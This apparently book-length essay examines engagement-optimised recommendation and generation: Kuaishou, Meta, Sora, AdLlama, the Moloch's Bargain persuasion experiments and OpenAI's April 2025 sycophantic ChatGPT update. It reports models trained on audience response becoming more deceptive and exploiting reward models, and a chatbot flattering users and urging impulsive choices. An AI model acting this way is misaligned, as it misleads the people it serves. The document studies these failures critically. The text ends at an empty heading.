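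Larger models predict behaviour better. When Kuaishou compared models with 15 million to 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), prediction errors fell as model size increased. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a version with 8 billion parameters and a reward adjusted for video length, because a long video can collect more watch time than a short one that people like just as much. In the report's A/B tests, time spent in the app rose by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite.

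Studies of model size mostly measure how well a model predicts behaviour. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026), for example, gives each model a user's history up to a cutoff date and checks its predictions against what the user did next. The study fits a separate curve for each task. According to the paper, the value of a larger model also depends on how important the task is and how good the existing system was. A model could improve steadily on such a test while learning more about people's impulses than about their considered preferences.

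### Longer histories on Instagram

Meta reported much larger increases in July 2026. Susan Li, its chief financial officer, said on its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that worldwide time spent on Instagram had grown by "double digits" over the previous year, largely because of better recommendations. Time spent on Facebook video had grown by 9%. A year earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had credited AI recommendations with increases of 6% on Instagram and 5% on Facebook, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025).

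These yearly comparisons are not experiments. Instagram's audience grew to 2 billion daily users, and Li did not say how much of the extra time came from having more people. The effect of a single change is much smaller. Meta's largest ranking improvement to date on Reels, Instagram's short videos, used a new model that draws on a longer history of each user's behaviour. It increased Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Somebody who opens Instagram ten times a day would open it one extra time about every 67 days. The two figures can both be right, because time and sessions are different measures and a year of small improvements can add up.

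Li called the accompanying rises in reshares and time spent "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". In 2018, however, Facebook's data scientists had found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

Meta is also changing what its ranking models can learn about each post. A large language model now analyses every public Reel and Feed post on Instagram, from its topics to its tone. This could help the feed serve users better, because data on a video's tone might help the system tell an angry viewer from a contented one. Li said that richer histories let Meta's models learn which engagements are more or less valuable to users. But the results she gave for the new Reels model covered sessions, reshares and time spent, which can't show whether it learned that difference.

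Researchers at Pinterest are more wary of putting generative models inside recommendation systems. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2025) argue that combining the two can harm users even when nobody intends it, and that attempts to prevent harm can sometimes cause it. One source of harm is a mismatch between users' input and the tendencies a generative model acquired in training. The paper classifies possible harms but does not measure how common they are.

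AI also helps Meta change its ranking faster. Li said that agents built on language models evaluate content, detect trends and test ranking changes, and that these agents accounted for more launches in the first half of 2026. If Meta judges their work by the usual engagement measures, it can find more ways to raise them with the same number of engineers.

### Two feeds of generated video

In autumn 2025 Meta and OpenAI both opened feeds in which AI made all the videos. Meta's feed, Vibes, let people watch, share and remix generated clips inside its Meta AI app. Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, asked whether TikTok's format could work when nearly everyone involved was a bot. In October Meta's managers told investors that retention looked good and that people were creating more than ten times as much media in the app as before, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags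 Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates*. Neither measure shows how many people used Vibes or for how long.

OpenAI launched its Sora app on 30 September 2025. In *Sora 2 is here*, the company listed doomscrolling, addiction and "RL-sloptimized feeds" (RL is reinforcement learning) among its concerns. It said it was not optimising for time spent in the feed and had designed the app "to maximize creation, not consumption". By default, the feed favoured people the user knew and videos likely to inspire the user to make their own. Users could also adjust the ranking by describing in ordinary words what they wanted to see, and the app periodically showed them questions about their well-being.

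Creation is still a kind of engagement, and the ranking still learned from behaviour. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists views, likes, comments, remixes and requests to see less of something among the possible signals, along with the user's ChatGPT history. The company used these signals to predict what a person might like to see and "riff off". The app did well by the company's own measure. Nearly everyone made a video on their first day, and 70% did so when they returned, according to *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, an OpenAI investor. But early users needed an invitation, and many had presumably come to try the generator.

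Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026) reports that Sora passed 1 million downloads faster than ChatGPT reportedly had, but had left the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States by January 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Kotaku, Sora's daily users peaked at about 1 million and then fell below 500,000, and the app was losing roughly $1 million a day.

That is between $1 and $2 a day for each daily user. Meta's apps brought in about 18 cents a day per daily user in the second quarter of 2026, averaged over all countries. A feed that gets everyone to generate videos is more expensive to run than an ordinary feed because each additional video takes a good deal of computing power to generate. OpenAI's only announced plan for charging users was to sell extra generations when demand was high.

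OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. A spokesperson told Engadget that demand for computing power was growing and that the research team would turn to simulating the physical world for robotics. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* also cites copyright disputes and fears inside the company that low-quality engagement videos would damage its brand. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the date developers' access ends.

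Sora's decline suggests that novelty alone doesn't keep people watching generated video. It gives little evidence about how a feed built to maximise watch time would perform, because OpenAI said it was aiming for something else.

Meta began testing Vibes as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico in February 2026, Social Media Today reported. Vibes was apparently still running when OpenAI announced Sora's closure, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform*. Zuckerberg and Li did not mention Vibes in their prepared remarks to investors that July, but Zuckerberg spoke about bringing generated images and video to people across Meta's platforms.

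### Generated video in ordinary feeds

Many people see generated clips without choosing an app devoted to them. Kapwing, which sells online video-editing tools, examined what YouTube recommends to accounts with little viewing history. *Where AI slop fits into algorithmic visibility* (Price, 2026) reports Kapwing's conclusion that a "substantial portion" of the videos was low-quality AI-generated content, or slop. Kapwing also identified channels that publish only slop, often several times a day, and earn money from advertising.

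Any such count depends on the definition of slop. Kapwing defined it as content produced quickly, published in bulk and designed to trigger engagement, and excluded videos whose makers used AI only for editing or translation. Viewers can't always tell how a clip was made, so they have to guess from its appearance or the rest of the channel. They may also disagree about whether it is low-quality. Kapwing also has a commercial interest in drawing attention to AI video.

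A new account shows what YouTube recommends when it has almost no data about the viewer and must rely on what keeps people watching in general. Regular users may see much more generated video or much less, depending on what they watch. The study counts recommendations, so it can't show whether slop is spreading because of platforms' incentives, as Price concludes, or because demand has changed, since some viewers may enjoy the clips. Kuaishou's experience with content farms is stronger evidence that a ranking system can promote more of this kind of material than is needed to keep users engaged, although those farms mainly recycled existing videos.

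### A generator inside the loop

On all these services, people still decide what to make. A platform could also let its engagement data steer the generator directly, in a closed loop:

1. The generator makes several versions of a clip, with different openings, voices, colours or pacing.
2. The platform shows each version to a random group of viewers.
3. It measures the average watch time for each version.
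4. It keeps the version with the highest average and discards the others.
5. The generator makes new variations on the winner, and the test begins again.

A simple calculation shows roughly how quickly this could work. Suppose each round tests ten versions, whose true average watch times vary around the previous winner's with a standard deviation of 5%. Suppose also that viewers differ so much that individual watch times have a standard deviation as large as their average. With 1,000 viewers per version, chance would shift each measured average by about 3%, and the version with the highest measured average would have a true average about 6.5% higher than the previous winner's. Ten rounds would raise watch time by about 88%. With only 100 viewers per version, the measurements would be less reliable, but ten rounds would still raise watch time by about 40%.

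Those figures assume that each winning version can be improved as much as the one before, which can't stay true for long. The versions would also need to be the same length, or longer clips could score higher just because of their length. But even the larger test would need only 100 generated clips and 100,000 viewings, which a big platform could collect very quickly. With so few clips to generate, the cost per viewing could be far lower than on Sora, where users kept making their own videos.

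Producer adaptation, in which creators copy whatever did well, is already a slower version of this loop. But people sometimes object to making what scores well. BuzzFeed's staff complained of pressure to make bad content, and the parties in Spain said they had tried to avoid harsh attacks. In an automated loop, nobody would have to make the next clip, so any objection would have to come from whoever chose the measure or watched the results.

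Tailoring a clip to one person would be harder, because that person would have to watch many near-identical versions. A platform would probably use a reward model to predict their reactions instead. The generator could then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, as image generators have done.

Kuaishou's reports and the statements by Meta and OpenAI do not describe such a loop running on videos in a feed. OneRec cannot make videos, and its engineers treat a set of codes that matches no existing video as an error. Sora came closer, because its feed favoured clips that people were likely to remix and could then promote the remixes. But people supplied the ideas, and OpenAI said that watch time wasn't the goal. Meta offers advertisers a tool that uses one advertisement's results to guide the design of the next, although the advertiser's staff remain involved.

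The full loop is therefore a forecast, though it needs no technology that these companies don't already have. Meta announced its video generator, Muse Video, on 7 July 2026. Three weeks later, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's apps would offer "a whole new and nearly infinite universe of personalized content" alongside posts from friends and creators. He expected this to make the apps more useful and engaging, but did not say whether people's watch time would determine what the generator made next.

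## Advertisements and posts written by models trained on audience response

Meta has already trained a language model on people's clicks to write advertising text. The model is used in Text Generation, a feature of Meta's advertising software. A bookshop might type in a line inviting people to visit at the weekend, and the model suggests other wordings, which the shop can use, edit or ignore. One ad can carry up to five versions of its text, and Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best.

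When Meta launched its ad text feature in November 2023, the underlying model had been trained only to imitate ads that a larger language model had rewritten to instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". An improved version also learned from rewrites by human contractors, but neither version was trained on click data. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta added click data to the training and tested the resulting model, AdLlama, with its advertisers.

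### A reward model made from clicks

Clicks depend on much more than wording, so comparing an ad for a restaurant with an ad for a house would reveal little about the writing. But advertisers on Facebook had long been testing several human-written texts for the same ad, with the image, title and target audience unchanged. If one version had a higher click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times the ad was shown), only the text or chance could explain the difference. The researchers kept English texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times and put together about 7 million pairs, each labelled with the version that did better.

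They used these pairs to train a reward model for ad text. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as Arena's reward model for images, so a text that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of having the higher click-through rate. Training uses a penalty for each pair:

penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the version that did better)

The penalty is 0.31 if the model gave that version a 73% chance, and 1.31 if it gave it a 27% chance. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average penalty over all the pairs. The finished model can then score texts nobody has seen, so a generator can learn from huge numbers of new texts without waiting for each one to collect thousands of views.

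The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, because adding 10 to all of them would leave every probability unchanged. A higher score means that a text should get more clicks than another version of the same ad. It doesn't indicate whether the ad is true, because the labels contained no information about that. The researchers also tried training a model to predict click-through rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

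On pairs it hadn't seen, the reward model picked the better version about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of its apparent mistakes are due to noise in the clicks. Suppose two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, and Facebook shows each 2,000 times. They would get 60 and 66 clicks on average, but nearly three times in ten the worse text would get more clicks by chance. A model that correctly picked the better text would then be marked wrong.

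A judge this weak is little help in choosing between two particular texts, but a generator trained on many of its judgments can still learn what the judge gets right on average, along with the judge's mistakes.

### Training the writer

AdLlama started from the improved imitation model, which has 7 billion parameters. The researchers then trained it to make this quantity as large as possible, averaged over many ads:

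score(*x*, *y*) − *β* × drift(*x*) − *α* × length(*y*)

Here *x* is the advertiser's original text, *y* is the model's new version, and the score comes from the reward model. The other two terms are penalties, and the engineers choose their weights, *β* and *α*.

The drift penalty discourages the model from moving too far from the one it started as. It uses a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

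drift(*x*) = average of ln(new model's probability of writing *y* ÷ original model's probability of writing *y*)

The average is over the texts the new model writes. If it writes exactly as the original does, the ratio is always 1 and the drift is zero. If it is ten times as likely as the original to write each of its texts, the drift is 2.3. Drift matters because the reward model learned from ads written by people, and its scores become less reliable for text that looks nothing like them.

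The length penalty is *α* times the number of tokens in the new text. Jiang and colleagues added it because the model tended to write ads that were too long. Suppose *α* is 0.01 and two texts have the same drift. A 40-token text that scores 1.2 drops to 0.8, and a 90-token text that scores 1.5 drops to 0.6, so training now favours the shorter one.

As with Arena's image generators, training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, here in small steps through an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. The main difference from training on ratings of chatbot answers is that thousands of Facebook users, rather than a few paid raters comparing two answers, had in effect rated each ad by clicking it or scrolling past.

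Even with both penalties, the model over-optimised. Its scores kept rising, but after a certain number of training steps it began to produce irrelevant and repetitive text. The researchers therefore used a version from earlier in training. To choose it, they needed a small number of human comparisons as well as a separate reward model trained on different data.

### What Meta's test measured

Meta ran an A/B test with 34,849 US advertisers from 16 February to 25 April 2024, giving about half of them AdLlama and the rest the improved imitation model. The researchers counted clicks and views on each advertiser's new ads in Facebook's mobile feed, leaving out ads meant only to raise brand awareness.

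Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than the comparison group's (p = 0.0296), after adjusting for differences between advertisers such as their earlier click-through rates. That is a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two more clicks for every thousand times Facebook showed an ad. The size of the effect is quite uncertain, since the standard error implies an increase of anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Without the adjustment, the rate was 3.04% in the comparison group and 3.44% with AdLlama, a difference of 13%.

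Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, about 19.9 per advertiser instead of 16.8, although they didn't create more ads. Jiang and colleagues infer from this behaviour that advertisers were more satisfied with the suggestions. The extra versions also make the main result harder to interpret, because they give Meta's delivery system more to choose from, which could raise the click-through rate even if the average suggestion were no better. The test doesn't separate the effect of more versions from the effect of better suggestions. It also doesn't compare AdLlama with unaided human writers, since the control group had an AI tool too.

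The researchers acknowledge that they trained on clicks as a proxy for the advertiser's real goal, which is usually a purchase, because purchases are so rare that they give a much noisier signal. They describe the gain as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment but do not report purchases. They also do not report checking whether the new texts were accurate or whether the people who clicked were glad they had. Clicks are therefore two steps removed from user welfare, because people who click may not buy, or may be unhappy with what they bought.

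An advertiser must approve each text before anyone sees it, which gives some protection against false claims, since a shop owner, for example, knows whether the shop has a sale on. But the owner also wants customers, and may not read five versions of an advertisement very carefully.

AdLlama was trained only once, on old ads. Jiang and colleagues suggest also training it on the results of the ads it writes, so that it could follow new trends and perhaps discover styles that nobody had tried. This would be close to the closed loop described for video, but advertisers would still have to approve the ads, which would be the only human step left.

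### Competing for a simulated audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests whether this kind of training makes a model less truthful. The title refers to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander about competitions that push everyone towards results nobody wants. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters, on three tasks: writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source in every task.

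The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters. Many come from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two messages, wrote its thoughts and chose one product, candidate or post.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages, training makes it more likely to produce the one that most of the audience preferred, and the other is discarded. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two messages, which might teach it why the audience preferred one. Neither method needs a separate reward model, and each training run took only an hour or two on a single processor.

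They then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The table gives the share of contests that each trained model won against its untrained version, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
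| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

El and Zou looked for harm by having GPT-4o check every message for particular faults. These are the percentages of messages it flagged, with the relative change from the untrained model in brackets.

| Fault and model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales, Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57%) | 1.27 (+40%) |
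| Misrepresentation in sales, Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 (+6%) | 2.60 (+14%) |
| Populism in elections, Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12%) | 29.87 (+12%) |
| Populism in elections, Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6%) | 24.97 (+8%) |
| Disinformation in elections, Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22%) | 7.23 (+27%) |
| Disinformation in elections, Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26%) | 6.41 (+26%) |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts, Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 (+6%) | 1.86 (+16%) |
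| Unsafe encouragement in posts, Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 (+27%) | 1.37 (+40%) |
| Disinformation in posts, Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139%) | 4.79 (+189%) |
| Disinformation in posts, Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 (−15%) | 5.53 (−29%) |

Most of the rates rose even though the models were instructed to stay faithful. The most widely quoted figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen's posts, where the count went from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. On the same task, Llama's count fell from about 80 to about 57. Llama produced more disinformation before training than Qwen did after it. Possibly Llama's posts were already often inaccurate and training happened to reward other qualities, but El and Zou don't establish why the two models differ.

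### Which gain went with which harm

The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by 6%, while text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14%.

The election figures mix models as well. The 4.9% gain in vote share is Llama's with text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism are Qwen's with rejection fine-tuning. Llama's own figures for disinformation and populism were 26.2% and 8.5%. The mismatches therefore don't always exaggerate the harm, since the correct disinformation figure, 26.2%, is higher than the abstract's 22.3%. Only the social media figures in the abstract all come from one model and one method. El and Zou presented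 the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 with the same figures paired in the same way.

A larger problem is that the abstract reports gains and harms on different scales. A "7.5% engagement boost" means that the trained model won 57.5% of contests, 7.5 percentage points above an even split. The 188.6% increase in disinformation is a relative change, equivalent to a rise of 3.1 percentage points. Both measures are legitimate, but presenting them together makes it look as if a small gain in engagement came with an enormous rise in disinformation.

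The labels also cover less than their names suggest. For disinformation, GPT-4o looked for numbers that were not in the source, so it would flag a correct figure taken from elsewhere but miss a lie that contained no numbers. One flagged post gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, as 80, when the article said at least 78. The populism check looked for charged phrases such as "the system is broken", which a candidate may sincerely believe. The misrepresentation check is closer to the ordinary meaning of deception, because it tested whether a pitch would probably count as an unfair or deceptive practice. In one example, the trained model invented a silicone case for a watch whose description didn't mention silicone.

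People reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts and mostly agreed with them, though less often on unsafe encouragement. El and Zou also ran each check three times, but this shows only how consistent GPT-4o is, not whether training the same model again would produce the same change. Qwen produced only about 9 misleading sales pitches before training and 15 afterwards, so the 57% rise could depend a good deal on luck.

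The two tables also show that the flagged messages can't explain most of the trained models' success. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of Llama's sales pitches after text feedback. If those pitches had won every contest and the rest had won half, Llama's win rate would have been 51.3%, but it was 55.9%. The same calculation for Qwen's posts gives 52.4%, but the actual rate was 57.5%. The rest of the improvement may have come from changes such as a livelier tone or exaggerations too mild for the checks to catch. One version of the watch-case pitch promised "high-quality materials", which is vague but hard to call false.

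### Would people respond in the same way?

Simulated shoppers are easier to fool than real ones in at least one way, because they choose between two pitches without handling the product, reading reviews or returning it. El and Zou acknowledge that real people could draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the harm.

The results also change with the simulated audience. When the experiments were repeated with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the trained models again won more contests than the untrained ones. Misrepresentation and populism rose as before, by an average of 18% and 19%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 77% with text feedback and fell by 12% with rejection fine-tuning. The claim that competition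 produces more misleading sales talk and more populist language therefore looks better supported than the claim that it produces more invented facts.

El and Zou tested one trained model on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback, and asked which made them more likely to buy. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% that the simulation predicted. The statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, but they came from only 38 people judging 49 products, so the result is less certain than its p-value of 0.00016 suggests.

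This result shows that appeal learned from a simulated audience can carry over to people. It doesn't show that people reward deception, because at a rate of 2.6% only one or two of the 49 pitches would have contained misrepresentation. The participants also only said what they would buy, rather than spending their own money.

The use of simulated audiences may be less of an objection if AI assistants start shopping for people. A seller would then have a reason to train its model on simulated customers, because the real customers would be language models too. El and Zou found existing safeguards patchy. When they tried to fine-tune one of OpenAI's models on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, but it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

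### Persuasion and accuracy in 77,000 people

Research on politics provides much stronger evidence from people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a position on one of 707 political issues, from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no such conversation. They also used a language model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims, and the model's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

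The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Of the models tested without special training, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most persuasive, moving opinion by almost 12 points. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion.

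Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model, using 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Unlike AdLlama, the chatbot itself didn't change. The reward model only chose among replies the chatbot might have written anyway, which limits how far this kind of optimisation can go.

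The table shows how this and other changes affected persuasion and accuracy, both in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Letting a reward model pick replies (two Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on successful conversations (two Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Using the March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
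| Telling the largest Llama model to make things up | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The first row is the closest match to the Moloch's Bargain experiments. A system that selected for its effect on real people became more persuasive and slightly less accurate, without anyone asking it to deceive. The much larger drop in accuracy between the two versions of GPT-4o came from undisclosed changes by OpenAI, so it can't be attributed to training on audience response. The commercial models gained less from the reward model than the Llama models did, about 0.6 points on average, possibly because their replies varied less and gave it less to choose from.

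Instructions affected accuracy more than the reward model did. The most persuasive of the eight prompts told the model to rely on facts and evidence. Across models, it moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only said to be as persuasive as possible. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o went from fewer than 10 checkable claims per conversation to more than 25, but the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

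The models described in LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) seem to have been persuasive because they produced a great deal of apparent evidence, and to have made more mistakes as they did so. The article describes the most persuasive arguments as tending to be the least accurate, but the study's evidence suggests that the falsehoods themselves didn't persuade people. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, but once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, having more false ones didn't help. Telling a model to invent information also made its claims less accurate without making it more persuasive.

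That finding is more hopeful than a direct trade-off, but people can still be misled. In the roughly 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the models moved opinion by 15.9 points and made about 22 claims per conversation. Nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate, which is between six and seven per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

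The researchers also tested two common worries, larger models and personal data. Training with ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, less than half the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. Giving the model information about the person added about 0.4 points. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that small models can become "as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". An 8-billion-parameter Llama matched the August 2024 GPT-4o when the reward model picked its replies, but that reward model was a trained version of GPT-4o, so the small model still relied on a large one.

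It is unclear how much of this applies to ads and posts. The researchers paid participants, and few people would otherwise spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about mortgage policy. People may look at an ad for only a second or two, which is too short for 22 claims. Training on clicks might therefore favour vague promises and urgent language over large amounts of evidence. This could mislead people without adding any claim that a fact-checker could mark as false.

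### Rewarding more than the response

If falsehoods contribute little to persuasion, developers should be able to remove many of them without losing much persuasiveness. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) supports this. It found that reinforcement learning on persuasive success alone substantially increased misbehaviour such as fabrication, because the reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion. It also found that combining a better starting model, explicit guidance on strategy and a reward that accounted for honesty could improve both the model's behaviour and its persuasiveness.

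In the simulated competitions of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that adapted only to win drifted towards deception. Honest agents could also win, but they needed more forceful rhetoric and tactics suited to each situation, whereas deceptive tactics worked in many situations. A developer who wanted one sales model for every product might therefore find it easier to train a dishonest one, even though an honest one could do as well with more effort.

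Some designs for commercial writing already include more than one goal. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) uses two small models to steer a language model as it writes, one towards features that attract readers and the other away from clickbait. An editor can adjust the strength of each to get anything from a neutral paraphrase to a livelier headline. For advertisements, *RELATE* (2026) trains a generator on a reward that combines creative quality, diversity and conversion rate (the share of people who go on to do what the advertiser wants). The conversion rate is closer than clicks to the advertiser's goal, but it doesn't measure whether buyers are pleased with what they bought.

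Each term added to a model's training score is another proxy that the model can exploit. If a developer penalised disinformation using El and Zou's check, which looks for numbers that aren't in the source, the model could avoid the penalty by leaving numbers out. An invented claim without numbers, such as that the watch case is made of soft and flexible silicone, would not lower its score.

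## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had to withdraw the update within days because the chatbot praised poor ideas, fuelled people's anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

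Two accounts describe what happened inside the company. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains the training and the tests. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. The accounts mostly agree but differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem before the release.

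### Version HH

The update changed GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used by default. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some users. Four employees said users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI.

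Staff also talk to each new model before its release, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss the model's sycophancy.

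In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results, but the employees' version suggests that the company had a more specific warning than it acknowledged.

OpenAI launched the update because users in the test had liked the model. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update had improved both intelligence and personality. Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. At the time,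 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. The Times identifies it as GG, the late March update, and notes that Altman had criticised "the last couple of" updates, including GG, as too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

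### How the ratings weakened the main reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score their answers. The criteria include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's description of how its models should behave). The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves, much as the weights in X's formula affect what appears in a feed.

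The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect.

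Each of these changes had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. But individually harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose, for illustration, that the main reward subtracts 1 point for a flattering answer and each of three changes adds 0.4 points. With any one change, flattery scores −0.6, so an engineer testing the changes one at a time would find no problem. With any two, it scores −0.2, and training still discourages it. With all three, it scores +0.2, and training encourages it.

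OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and others emphasised different causes. The Times reports a simpler explanation, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted that message, which supposedly instructed the model to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI says its Sunday change to the instructions removed much of the harm, but this doesn't show that the original instructions caused it, because new instructions can also suppress behaviour learned in training.

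User preferences had influenced GPT-4o long before April. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes how OpenAI came to rely more on one-click feedback from users and less on evaluations by professionals. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

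Schechner and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily in this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. These versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates.

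### Why the tests approved it

OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs before users see a model, covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. HH generally did well on them. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it. According to the Times, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

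The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. These closely resembled the signals OpenAI had used in training. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings should earn more of them in a test, whether it has become more helpful or more flattering. People also rate an answer before they have tried its advice. Someone might give a thumbs-up to an answer that encourages them to leave their job, months before they find out whether leaving was wise.

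The complaints don't prove that most people disliked HH, since its loudest critics may not have been typical and the users in the A/B test preferred it. OpenAI probably withdrew a version whose answers the average user would have picked when choosing between two. It was right to do so if those choices were a poor guide to user welfare, which nobody had measured.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using people's feedback.

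### Preferring the answer that does harm

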